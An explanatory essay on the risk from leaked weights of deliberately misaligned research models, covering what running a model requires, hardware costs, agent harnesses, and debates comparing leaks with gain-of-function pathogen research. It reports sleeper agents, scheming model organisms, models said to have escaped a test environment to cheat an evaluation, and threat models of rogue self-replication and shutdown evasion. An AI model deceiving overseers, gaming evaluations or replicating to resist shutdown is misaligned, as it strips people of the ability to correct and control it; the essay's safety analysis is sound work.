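# Why leaked model weights do nothing until someone runs them, and who might run a misaligned model

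## What a weights file is and what it needs before it can act

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, which developers store in ordinary files. Most developers try to train models that are helpful and honest, but some AI safety researchers deliberately train models to deceive, to scheme against the people who run them or to give harmful advice. They do this to study these failures in a laboratory before they appear in a product. Researchers call such a deliberately misaligned model a "model organism", after the fruit flies and mice used in biology.

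A model's weights have leaked when they reach people their makers did not choose. A thief might copy the files, an employee might take them, or someone might expose them by setting the wrong permission on a storage folder. If the weights of a model trained to be misaligned leaked and nobody ran them, the model would do nothing.

A leaked weights file sitting on a disk does nothing, and the numbers in it stay the same. Weights are used in a computation, and until a machine runs that computation there is no output, planning or deception. The risk from a leak therefore depends largely on what someone would have to add to the files to run the model, and on how hard those additions are to get.

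### Why anyone builds such a model

*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 essay by researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argued for deliberately building deception into a model. The researchers complained that the field had almost no strong evidence about the failures it feared most, chiefly models that trick their own developers. Tools for reading a network's internals seemed years away from catching a deceptive model, and a model skilled at deception would pass tests of its behaviour. Researchers who had built in the deception themselves would know it was there, and could check which methods detect it and which remove it.

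A 2026 post, *Three types of model organism*, sorts these models by purpose. A worst-case model is built to be as hard as possible for a safety technique to handle. Sleeper agents, for example, behave well until a particular trigger appears in the input, and researchers use them to test whether safety training can remove behaviour that stays hidden during the training. A natural model comes from a training process that a company might plausibly use, with some realistic change. For instance, fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) on one narrow task can leave a model misaligned well outside that task, and researchers reproduce the effect to learn what causes it. A constructed model is a direct attempt to build the kind of model people fear. The post's example, from a report by Apollo Research (which tests AI models for deception), is a model trained using a written specification for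 scheming, a method no developer would use for a product.

These categories overlap. Readers of the post pointed out that worst-case and constructed models both involve optimising directly for a bad property. But researchers need a worst-case model to be hard to fix, while they need a constructed model to resemble the real danger closely enough that they can learn something about it.

The distinction matters in a leak because someone who ran a stolen sleeper agent without knowing its trigger would probably see a well-behaved model, while someone who ran a constructed schemer might see it scheme within hours.

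### From file to action, one link at a time

The Anthropic essay proposed fine-tuning existing models rather than training new ones from scratch. Fine-tuning changes the values of the weights but normally not their number or arrangement, so a published model is a good guide to what a leaked model of the same design would need to run. One example is Qwen3.6-27B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, which has 27 billion parameters, or individual weights. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download it. A research group might fine-tune a copy to deceive, and that copy might leak.

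What the thief has is a set of large files full of numbers. A small configuration file that records the network's shape usually comes with them, and so does a tokenizer, which converts text into integers and back. If the chain stops at this point, people can copy the files, delete them or study them, and the model can do nothing. (Someone could hide ordinary malicious code in such a file. In that case the code might run, and the model still would not.)

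Next, a program copies the numbers from disk into memory, normally that of a GPU, a processor that does many multiplications at once. Loading gives the model no new abilities. If nothing more happens, the numbers stay in the GPU's memory and its arithmetic units do no calculations.

The instructions for using the numbers are in separate software, the inference code, which loads the weights and computes an output from an input. This code has to match the network's design. FriendliAI's *NVFP4 Accuracy Benchmarks* lists 64 layers for Qwen3.6-27B, 48 of one type and 16 of another, in a fixed repeating pattern. Software that did not implement both types could not run the model, even with a complete set of files. New releases can require newer versions of the software. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide to running a large French model at home, tells users of the free program llama.cpp to get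 a version that supports that model. With matching code, the operator has a server that is ready for requests, but it computes no text until it receives one.

A request is a prompt, the text a running model responds to. The network is a function from input to output, so without a prompt there is nothing to compute. A prompt can be anything from a single word to a long set of instructions. If the model is a sleeper agent, the trigger could appear only in the prompt.

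Now the computation starts. The tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the inference code pushes them through all 64 layers. At the far end comes one score for each entry in the vocabulary, which for this model has 248,320 entries. The code turns the scores into probabilities: if token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*)

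where the temperature *T* is a setting that the operator picks. A low temperature favours the top-scoring token and a high one spreads the chances out. The code draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. If the chain stopped after a single pass, the model's whole contribution would be a fragment such as "The". Left to repeat, the loop produces sentences, computer code or a plan, until the model emits an end marker or reaches a length limit. Then the machine goes quiet again. The weights are the same after the run as before it, and the model keeps no memory of the exchange unless some other program saves the text and feeds it back in.

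Misalignment has no effect until this loop runs. Training a model to deceive changes which tokens score highly after which prompts. It does not add a background process, and the model computes nothing between requests, so it cannot plot then. One can still reasonably say that a deceptive model stored on a disk has a bad aim, in the sense that it would behave badly if someone ran it.

A running model only produces text. If it writes a command to delete a directory, the directory remains until something executes the command. To act, the model needs a harness, a program that passes its outputs to tools and returns the results. The harness lists the available tools in the prompt and checks each output for a tool request in an agreed format. When it finds one, it carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. Over a few hundred repetitions, the model can explore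 a computer, write and test programs, or send messages.

The person who sets up a harness decides how much it permits, and this setting is not part of the weights. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave Claude and GPT models a harness with one tool, a command line, and had it approve every command automatically. For the Qwen models, they used two free coding harnesses in a mode that skips the usual request for human approval.

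Experiments that tested whether a model could set up a working copy of itself on another machine also show that copying the weights is not enough. In 27 runs with Qwen3.6-27B, the software agent copied the weights to the second machine. It also got a server running there in 16 of those runs. In the other 11, no server started, so the copy did nothing.

A model's operator is whoever supplies the hardware, the inference code, the prompt and, if the model is to act, the harness. The operator is usually a person or a company.

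### Talking and acting

Chat requires the hardware and software that generate the model's replies, but not a harness, the software that lets a model use tools. A person types, the model answers, and the person decides what to do with the answer. A misaligned model can still do damage this way, but only through the people who read its answers. For example, someone might follow its bad medical advice or send a fraudulent letter it wrote.

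A harness turns the model's text directly into actions, and nobody has to approve each one. If the machine running it has no network connection, the model can do little damage beyond that machine. The harness doesn't supply passwords, payment accounts or internet access. The operator has to provide these, or the model has to get them from something it finds or breaks into once it is running.

In practice, it takes little work to go from chatting with a model to letting it act. Unsloth offers a desktop application that downloads a model, opens a chat window, and can connect the model to coding agents and web search. Someone who installed it for conversation could have an agent working a few minutes later. The distinction still matters because a model that lies in a chat window must fool a user who may be suspicious, while a model with a command line and automatic approval can act without anyone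 checking first.

### How much memory, and what it costs

Hardware sounds like the serious obstacle, and the sum that decides it is short:

memory needed ≈ (number of parameters × bytes per parameter) + working memory

Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes (16 bits), so 27 billion parameters take 54 GB. One version of the A100, an older NVIDIA data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory, which leaves 26 GB for everything else.

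Most of the working memory holds intermediate results for the text so far, so that the code need not recompute them for every new token. Engineers call this store the key-value (KV) cache. In Qwen3.6-27B, only 16 of the 64 layers keep a store that grows with the text. Each of the 16 has four heads (parallel units that look back over earlier text), and each head saves one key and one value of 256 numbers each. The total is 16 × 4 × 2 × 256 = 32,768 numbers per token, or about 65 kilobytes at two bytes per number. A chat of 4,000 tokens needs roughly a quarter of a gigabyte. The model's full standard context of 262,144 tokens, about the length of one long novel, needs about 17 GB. At full context, the weights and cache total 71 GB, which fits on one A100 with a little room for overheads.

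Air and colleagues ran this model on that card and put the rent at $1 to $2 an hour. Renting the card overnight for eight hours would cost $8 to $16.

They also ran a larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter it would take up 244 GB, but their copy took up about 119 GB, close to one byte per parameter. It ran on two H100s, the generation after the A100, with 160 GB of memory between them. They put the rent at $5 to $8 an hour, and prices have not changed much since. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) also gave a median advertised rate of $3.53 for mid-October, so two H100s cost about $5.50 an hour at the transaction price and about $7 at the advertised rate.

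The largest models need more memory than some eight-GPU servers have. Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, according to documentation from Mistral, the French company that makes it. The network uses only about 49 billion of them for any one token. This saves computation but hardly reduces the memory needed, because the next token may use different parameters, so all of them have to be available. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that the main version uses one byte per parameter and takes up 1.06 TB. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB in total, which barely holds the weights and leaves too little for the cache, so the published instructions call for two such servers or one with eight of the newer B300s. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, is a larger download, which Willison (2026) recorded at 1.56 TB. That is only about four and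 a half bits per parameter, so its makers had evidently compressed it before they published it.

Compression, or quantisation, means storing each number with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to four usually leaves the file larger than a quarter of its original size, because engineers keep the more sensitive parts of the network at higher precision. NVIDIA (2026) compressed Qwen3.6-27B this way and reported a reduction of about 2.5 times. That would bring 54 GB down to around 22 GB, which fits within the 32 GB of memory on a high-end gaming card. Test scores hardly changed. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the four-bit version scored 85.5%, compared with 86.0% for an eight-bit version.

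The four-bit version of Mistral Large 4 is 610 GB instead of 1.06 TB. It runs on four B200 or B300 GPUs, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Four B200s cost about $38 an hour, or a little over $300 for an eight-hour night, at the late-November rates in *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026).

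| Model and storage | Size of weights | Hardware that runs it | Approximate rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, 16 bits | 54 GB | one A100 (80 GB) | $1–2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, about 8 bits | 119 GB | two H100s | $5–8 |
| Mistral Large 4, mostly 4 bits | 610 GB | four B200s | $38 |
| Mistral Large 4, 8 bits | 1.06 TB | eight B300s | $87 |

Heavier compression lets a model run on cheaper machines but lowers its quality. Unsloth measured how often compressed copies of Mistral Large 4 ranked the same next token first as the reference version did. A 605 GB copy at about four bits per weight matched the reference 97.8% of the time. A copy at about one bit per weight matched it 90.6% of the time and took up 233 GB, small enough for a desktop Mac with 256 GB of memory.

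Those tests measure ability. They don't show whether a behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into a model would survive compression equally well. A sleeper agent's response to its trigger, for example, might stay intact or weaken in four-bit storage, so an operator who wanted that misbehaviour would have to check.

### Getting the missing parts

None of the parts is rare. On December 3, 2026, the *Cloud GPU Rental Live* index listed 82 offers to rent GPUs by the hour from companies such as RunPod and Vast.ai. The cheapest for its size was a 50-cent-an-hour card with 192 GB of memory, more than enough for the 27-billion-parameter model.

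The software needed to run a model is free. *Qwen3.6 27B GGUF*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists several free programs that will run the model and gives the commands to start them. vLLM, the most widely used of the programs in these guides, can start a server with a one-line command. Running open models is now a common skill. NVIDIA's compressed version of Qwen3.6-27B alone had about 1.57 million downloads in a month. The two coding harnesses that Air and colleagues used with the Qwen models are also open source. In their successful runs, a software agent completed the whole set-up on a new machine in 30 minutes to an hour, including the transfer of 119 GB of weights for the larger model.

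If everyone leaves the model alone, it will have done nothing by morning, but an interested person with a credit card could have it answering questions before midnight. Running a model of this size takes too little money and skill for either to be much of a barrier. At a trillion parameters, the money and skill required begin to deter hobbyists, but not companies or well-funded criminal groups.

### A leak is not quite a release

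A company that deliberately publishes a model's weights wants strangers to be able to run the model, and the release comes with most of what they need to do it. Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 on October 29, 2026. It had given Unsloth early access, so compressed copies and a step-by-step guide were ready on the first day. Free inference programs also added support for the model's design.

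*Model Organisms of Misalignment* argued that, as long as nobody released the models publicly, the concrete risk was limited to a model that could influence its own researchers, break out of its data centre or do something else highly dangerous from a narrow deployment. That condition covers what researchers decide to do, but a leak puts the weights in other hands without their decision. If whoever has the weights then posts them on a public site, the result is much like a public release, except that nobody has written instructions for running the model.

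The missing instructions would matter for some models. A leaked fine-tune of Qwen3.6-27B would run on software that a million people already have, while a misaligned version of a company's private model might have a design that no public program supports. A thief who took those weights without the inference code would have to work out how the layers fit together from only the names and sizes of the stored arrays. That could take a capable engineer days or much longer, depending on how unusual the design was. However, a thief with access to one company server may well have taken the code too.

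## Three views of how much protection this gives

All sides of this debate accept that a weights file does nothing by itself, but they disagree about how much protection this gives. Some people think the need for an operator makes a leaked model far less dangerous than an escaped pathogen, which spreads without anyone's help. Others expect someone to run the model, so they think the need for an operator gives little protection. Still others think a model needs an operator only once, because a capable model could find its own hardware after it starts running.

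Most of the arguments come from related debates, such as whether to build misaligned models at all, or whether companies should publish the weights of ordinary models. They apply to leaks too, though some only in part.

### The operator as a real barrier

Comparisons with biology usually start from gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more contagious or more deadly in order to study it. The fear is that the pathogen gets out. *Is there a case for AI gain-of-function research?*, a short forum post, asked whether AI researchers who train dangerous behaviour into models run the same risk. The post imagined a component that turns a network into a "gradient hacker", a model that manipulates its own training. In the standard biological story, a laboratory engineers a pathogen, the pathogen leaks by accident and a pandemic follows. The author could not see how the AI version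 would happen by accident. Someone would have to cut out part of another network's weights and put the dangerous component in its place, and nobody does that by mistake. (The author labelled the post as thinking aloud and did not endorse its conclusions.)

The same reasoning applies to a whole leaked model. Someone who wants to run a stolen model has to take several deliberate steps and could give up or be caught at any of them, whereas a laboratory worker can carry a virus home without noticing. The person running the model can also switch the machine off afterwards. On this view, the harm from a leak is roughly what a limited number of people choose to do, for as long as each of them keeps paying for hardware. That harm could still be serious, but it would not grow by itself as an epidemic does.

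The size of the largest models gives some protection against misuse. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), serving and fine-tuning the biggest open-weight models takes enough expertise that the risk of misuse comes mostly from well-resourced actors. But a government or a rich criminal group is a more dangerous operator than a hobbyist, and size gives little protection with smaller models.

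The 2023 essay *Model Organisms of Misalignment* lists danger as the first objection to its own proposal. The researchers accepted that they wanted to build models more dangerous than any that would otherwise exist, but answered that the models of the time could not do serious harm even if they were deceptive. The best of them still failed the Alignment Research Center's test of autonomous replication. The researchers also expected fine-tuning to add little capability, so a deceptive model would be about as capable as the model it came from. They wanted to do the work "early and often", because the risk would be lowest with the earliest, smallest models that could show the failure being studied.

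According to the essay, the only remaining dangers are those of a narrow deployment, such as a break-out from the data centre, "so long as model organisms of misalignment are not released publicly".

This argument relies less on the need for an operator than it might appear to. If that need were strong protection in itself, public access to the weights would hardly matter, but the researchers evidently thought it would. They were reassured because the models were weak and the weights were kept from outsiders. The essay does not discuss theft or accidental exposure.

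Several of the essay's premises have changed since 2023:

- Replication is no longer something that the best models fail at. Air and colleagues showed in 2026 that even some freely downloadable models could break into a poorly defended test server and set up a working copy there.
- Models have broken out. In July 2026, OpenAI said that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face in order to cheat on an evaluation, as Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, reported. These were not deliberately misaligned models.
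- Developers are less sure that their models cannot do serious harm. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

The premise about fine-tuning may well still be true, but it implies only that a misaligned model would be about as capable as its starting point, and the starting points are now much stronger. The advice to use the smallest model that shows a failure still makes sense. The researchers said their answers mostly dealt with the concerns "for now" and recommended revisiting them after some progress.

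Another defence of the research does not depend on how capable models are. In a forum argument, one defender replied that many laboratory-made failures carry no leak risk. The defender's main example was a weak model that researchers train against a weak overseer (the person or program that checks its work) to see what happens when the model tries to overpower the overseer. A thief would gain little from stealing that model, because its opponent was deliberately weak. Another participant pointed out that researchers can use a harmless stand-in for the bad behaviour. To test whether an oversight process catches sabotage, for example, they can train a model to insert a bug that deletes one particular worthless file. How well this works varies, because a model trained on a harmless stand-in may also learn something worse.

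The same defender accepted that some of the work carries real risk, for instance when researchers fine-tune a model on tasks near a dangerous capability to see how close the model already is to having it. In such cases, the defender wanted to weigh the risks against the benefits, as people should with gain-of-function research on viruses. The defender also thought outside oversight was reasonable, because people tend to underestimate the risks of their own work and those who worry least are the most likely to do risky work. So the protection depends partly on which model leaks. A toy model would be close to harmless no matter who ran it.

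### An operator will turn up

The need for an operator protects people only if nobody who gets the weights becomes a harmful one. Suppose that *n* people obtain a copy and that each of them, independently, has a small chance *p* of running it in a harmful way. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each holder has a probability *p* of one in a thousand of running the model, the chance that at least one of them does is about 10% with a hundred holders, 63% with a thousand, and more than 99% with five thousand. These numbers are only illustrative, because real holders are not independent or alike. A thief, for example, had some reason to steal the file and so may be more likely to run it. Still, a small *p* protects well while few people have the weights, but hardly at all once they are on a popular public site.

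This matters more because the developer can't reliably take the file back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which people use through OpenAI's own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights, which were downloaded from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month. A company can stop offering such a model, which makes it harder to get, but nobody has a reliable way to prevent people from using and sharing existing copies.

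Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". They also expect little from licences. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but the models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes anyway, and someone who steals weights has not agreed to any licence.

The developer also loses its usual means of controlling the model. Zhang notes that a company can update the safety filters, revoke a user's access, monitor use or shut the model down when it runs on the company's own servers. The company cannot do any of this to a copy on someone else's machine, or send that copy a correction. Casper and colleagues write that filters around a model are "trivial" to disable for anyone who holds the weights, and that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards inside any model. They think protective techniques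 can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently laborious.

*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes many open-weight models that people have fine-tuned to carry out harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. This is evidence that some people are willing to run models that do what they are told, but it is weaker evidence that anyone would run a model that might act against them.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that publishing a powerful model's weights makes it harder to ensure that people deploy it in an aligned way. This is harder still if the model was deliberately misaligned, because anyone who runs it unchanged is running a misaligned model. To make it safe, the operator would have to know that something was wrong and then do extra work to fix it.

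These writers are discussing models that companies release on purpose, not leaked ones. A company planning a release can keep dangerous material out of the training data, try to make the safeguards hard to remove, and let a few users try the model before everyone else. Casper and colleagues treat all of these as unsolved technical problems, but a developer can at least attempt them. If a research model leaks, its developers may have attempted none of them, since they never expected strangers to have it, and they may not even know it has leaked.

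A stolen model may have only one holder, whereas a popular published model soon has thousands. If investigators reach the thief before he or she shares the file, they might recover it, though they could never be certain that no other copy existed. The argument that a leak cannot be undone applies in full only once the weights are public. Until then, much depends on how quickly the developer notices the theft.

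Some forum discussions of deliberately misaligned models raise the possibility of a "lab leak". One commenter said the arguments for creating small-scale versions of dangerous AI failures are the same ones people use to justify gain-of-function research. The commenter did not think this settled the matter, but thought too few people were pessimistic enough about how their plans could fail. Another commenter imagined a laboratory's controls failing and its model spreading widely. This commenter expected an unconstrained misaligned model on the internet to do far more damage than a constrained and possibly aligned one, and thought it would probably be an existential risk in itself. The commenter later came to dislike the remark but was still concerned about a leak.

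*Is there a case for AI gain-of-function research?* doubted that AI accidents would resemble biological ones, but called the argument from malicious actors "probably stronger" for AI than for biology. If someone published the component that turns a network into a gradient hacker, a malicious person could insert it into an otherwise harmless training run and would need fewer resources to produce a misaligned AI. Another reason, which the post does not give, is that a file is easy to copy perfectly, whereas someone with a stolen virus sample has to keep it alive and grow more of it.

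Both of the post's judgements could be right. If so, the need for someone to deliberately run the weights would prevent most accidents but do little to stop people who want to cause harm, and most of the danger from a leak would come from those people.

People who trust the barrier can reply that companies have been publishing powerful weights for years without a catastrophe. Özcan and colleagues granted in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warned against treating this as evidence of safety because the models' capabilities were advancing so quickly. The warning is fair, but the record so far also cannot show that an operator will do something terrible. It shows that people will run almost anything, and that most of what they do with it is not catastrophic.

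### A model may need an operator only once

Both positions assume that a person must start each harmful run. If a running model can set up more copies of itself, one operator might be enough for many runs, and that operator's wishes might soon stop mattering.

In 2024 METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced a threat model, or account of how a harm could come about, called rogue replication. According to Air and colleagues, METR defined autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. This threat differs from ordinary misuse because the agent could keep operating after the person who started it stopped being involved.

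RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests by Black, Stickland and colleagues, divides the abilities an agent would need to do this into four areas: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out of where they are stored, replicating onto new computers, and persisting on those computers for long periods.

A leak removes some of these obstacles. Getting the weights out of a company is a serious obstacle for a model, and Air and colleagues count it among the extra barriers that a rogue frontier model would face. If the model has leaked, the thief has already done this, and an operator then provides the first machine. The model still has to reach other hardware before the operator loses interest or stops paying the rent, and then avoid being removed from it.

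Suppose someone rents a GPU overnight, gives a leaked model a command line, internet access and automatic approval of every command, sets it a task and leaves it unattended. If the model never leaves the rented machine, it stops when the rental ends. But if it has set up a copy on a computer the operator doesn't know about, with inference code, a prompt and a harness, switching off the original won't stop the copy. The operator may not know the copy exists, and even one who regretted running the model could do little except warn others.

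In their discussion section, Air and colleagues describe two ways self-replicating AI could start. In one, a person deliberately launches an AI worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer and uses a model to choose its methods. Ordinary worms already spread by themselves, but a model could also let a worm find weaknesses in unfamiliar systems and change tactics when defenders respond. They think both criminals and government-aligned groups have reasons to want this, including espionage, sanctions evasion and keeping access to networks they have already broken into. They also think people with few resources may soon be able to launch such a worm.

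In the other, an agent copies itself on its own initiative. Here Air and colleagues distinguish whether a model tries to replicate (propensity) from whether it would succeed (capability). They allow that current systems may have no lasting motive to replicate. But developers are training models to work alone on longer and longer tasks, and a model with a long task does better if it keeps running, controls more resources and avoids shutdown. Air and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work that predicts this kind of training will lead to self-preservation, even if no developer wants it.

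A model that researchers deliberately trained to seek power or resist shutdown may already have some of the propensity to replicate. Air and colleagues told ordinary models to replicate, so they did not examine a model with both the ability and the propensity. That combination should worry people most about a leak, but it applies to only some of the models that researchers build. A model trained to give bad medical advice, for example, has no obvious reason to copy itself.

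The barriers to running a rogue model could also fall. The most capable models need specialised hardware, which limits where a copy could run. Air and colleagues suggest that a capable agent might get around this by training a smaller model to imitate itself, handing its task to a different model that is easier to run, or finding more efficient software for running its current model. The first two would leave the leaked weights behind. The goal would then spread through other models, which a search for copies of the leaked file would miss.

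Air and colleagues write that once many copies were running, there would be "no single off switch", so someone would have to find and disable every copy. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) think small models may be months away from being able to replicate across cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. These copies would also have no central off switch, though they might spread slowly. If Zhou and Freeman are right, a small model would be no safer to leak than a large one in this respect, which weakens the case for the 2023 advice to start small.

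*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, adds an evolutionary argument. Copies that were better at evading detection, making money or resisting interference would outcompete the rest, and this could lead to a "point of no return" after which people could not restore oversight. But this selection requires copies to differ, and copies of a weights file are identical. The differences would have to come from the prompts, notes and tools that each copy passed on, or from agents that fine-tuned their successors. Creating such differences takes much more ability than copying files and starting a server.

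In an online debate about rogue AIs replicating themselves, one person who defended the worry thought the world could shut them out of most of the GPU supply. The defender did not claim that rogue AIs could get 5% of the world's GPUs, or that replication skills alone would let an AI take over or do significant damage. In a similar exchange, a sceptic thought it would be hard to stop an AI from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop it from spending the money on computing power. Someone replied that this would mean preventing people from buying or renting ordinary eight-GPU servers, which could be quite difficult.

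Anthropic and OpenAI have given replication less weight in their policies over time. Anthropic's safety policy at first listed autonomous replication among the capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards. Air and colleagues report that the 2024 version reduced it to a "checkpoint" and that the 2026 version dropped it from those triggers. OpenAI moved it from the capabilities it tracks to a research category, so it no longer delays a release. Someone who trusts the operator barrier could take these changes as a sign that the developers do not consider replication alone very dangerous. The changes are weak evidence that the problem has gone away, though, because models were getting better at replicating in the same period.

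### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions.

1. Do pathogens really need less help than models do? The reassuring comparison sets a virus that needs only an unlucky host against a model that needs a willing technician. If pathogens depend on more than that, or models on less, the operator barrier is less special than it looks.

2. Who would choose to run a misaligned model? Those who expect an operator to turn up are relying on the size of the crowd. Their opponents can answer that a criminal would rather have a model that follows orders, in which case *p* might be very small even among people who mean harm.

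3. Could a misaligned model start running without anyone choosing it? The barrier is strongest if running the model takes a knowing decision. Somebody who ran it under the wrong name, or a program that loaded it automatically, would supply everything it needed without having made that decision.

4. How far could a running copy spread without its operator? One careless night is enough only if the model can find suitable machines, get into them and remain there. If it cannot, each new run needs another person, and the number of willing operators again limits the harm.

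5. How much harm would a leak add to what is already possible? One participant in the forum debate thought that creating new pathogens is a bad idea because they would probably never appear otherwise, whereas misaligned AI is likely to appear anyway. If equally capable models are already free to download, a leak could be impossible to reverse and still change little.

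## Whether pathogens really need less help than models do

A weights file does nothing until someone runs it, and some people find the comparison with pathogens reassuring for that reason. But a virus on a door handle does nothing either, and it can multiply only inside someone's cells. If pathogens also depend on outside help, the difference between an escaped virus and a leaked model has to lie in the kind of help each one needs.

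### What critics of gain-of-function research fear

Gain-of-function research can make a pathogen deadlier, more contagious, or able to infect new kinds of host. Scientists do this to predict how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines and other countermeasures, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

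In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) stopped funding the pathogen research it considers most dangerous. Its policy lists seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful or more transmissible and reviving an extinct one. The ban covers research that could seriously harm society and that either aims at one of these outcomes or runs a substantial risk of reaching it. The American Society for Microbiology replied that the categories were so broad that the ban would impede the country's response to outbreaks.

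The critics' main fear is an accidental leak. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argued that even a moderate programme of such research would put many lives at risk, including under optimistic assumptions about each laboratory's safety. They wanted scientists to do the research only if its benefits outweighed the risk and no safer method could provide those benefits.

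Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, counted 70 reported leaks from laboratories between 1901 and 2024. Of these, 56 led to cases in the community and 29 to deaths. Most stayed small, but the critics worry about the rare outbreak that grows large.

Estimates of that risk vary widely. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the yearly chance that an accident in American research of this kind would start a global pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%. A 2017 paper, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, doubled those figures because Gryphon had judged deliberate misuse about as serious a risk as accidents, then quadrupled them on the assumption that only a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. The result is 0.016% to 0.8% a year, or roughly one chance in 600 to one in 13 over ten years.

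### A virus particle is inactive too

Influenza has a genome of about 13,800 letters, which would fit on a few printed pages. American Scientist's *The Fear of the Known* (2012) explains that this is enough to get the virus into a cell and take over part of the cell's machinery, but not enough for the virus to copy itself alone. The bacterium that causes anthrax can survive even longer without a host. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* describes its spore form as a "highly stable quiescent entity" that can survive for decades. A spore in the soil is much like a weights file on a disk, because the bacterium multiplies only after the spore germinates inside an animal.

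The biosecurity scholar Michael Montague turned this dependence into a general rule in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), writing that replication is "never a stand-alone feature". A pathogen needs a compatible host. A prion, a misfolded protein that makes others misfold, needs tissue that produces the normal protein. An invasive species needs a habitat where its competitors are weak. In each case the surroundings are far more complicated than the thing that spreads through them. The virus that causes COVID-19 has about 29,900 letters of genetic code, while the human genome has 2.91 billion, nearly 100,000 times as many.

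Montague concluded that at least 99% of how an agent spreads depends on its environment, and that nobody can work out its spread from its design alone. The 99% is his judgement, based on how much more complex the environment is than the agent, not a measurement. It is also a weaker answer to the critics than it seems, because a small change to the agent can still determine whether it spreads.

Montague also wrote that the most feared agents "spread themselves", by which he meant they travel far beyond the place of release without any delivery system. This fits the rest of his argument because, although such an agent depends completely on its hosts, they supply what it needs without anyone arranging it.

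Hosts for a human virus are everywhere, and the machinery it needs is always running in each of them, but few computers are ready to run a large model.

Infection also needs no decision by the host. A person can catch influenza by sitting in the wrong room, but a computer doesn't start running a model because the files have arrived. (This isn't true of all software. An ordinary computer worm exploits a flaw that makes the machine execute it.)

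Infection itself causes a cell to make new virus particles, whereas a running model produces only text unless its harness lets it copy its weights and start a server elsewhere.

### Counting cases and running copies

Epidemiologists summarise how well something spreads with the reproduction number, *R*, the average number of new cases that each case produces. If one person starts an outbreak, the expected number of new cases in generation *n* is *R<sup>n</sup>*. At *R* = 2, the tenth generation has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 new cases, and the outbreak has reached 2,047 people, including the first.

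At *R* = 0.5, the first person causes half a case on average, then a quarter, then an eighth:

0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1

When *R* is below 1, one case leads on average to *R* / (1 − *R*) further cases in total before the outbreak ends. That is one further case at *R* = 0.5 and nine at *R* = 0.9, and the number grows without limit as *R* approaches 1. Above 1, cases keep multiplying until hosts run short or people change their behaviour.

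*R* is an average, so chance matters early in an outbreak. If the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of two, about one in five outbreaks that start from a single person will die out on their own. A dangerous virus can therefore leak from a laboratory without causing an epidemic.

The number breaks down into three parts:

*R* = contacts per day × chance that a contact causes infection × days infectious

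If an infected person has ten contacts a day for five days, with a 4% chance of infecting each contact, they infect two people on average (*R* = 2). Halving the contacts lowers *R* to 1, which is why closing schools can stop an epidemic without changing the virus.

To apply this to a model, we have to define the terms. A host would be a machine with enough memory, compatible inference code and something to supply prompts. A contact would occur when the weights reach such a machine, and an infection when a copy starts running there. Only running copies would count as cases, because a stored copy cannot produce anything.

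*R* is zero for a file nobody runs. Ten thousand people might download it, but a download by itself has no chance of starting the model, and the number of contacts multiplied by zero is zero. *R* is also zero for a model that someone runs only in a chat window, unless it persuades its user to set up another copy. *R* can rise above zero if the model has a harness and a network connection, and experiments on replication are needed to measure how far.

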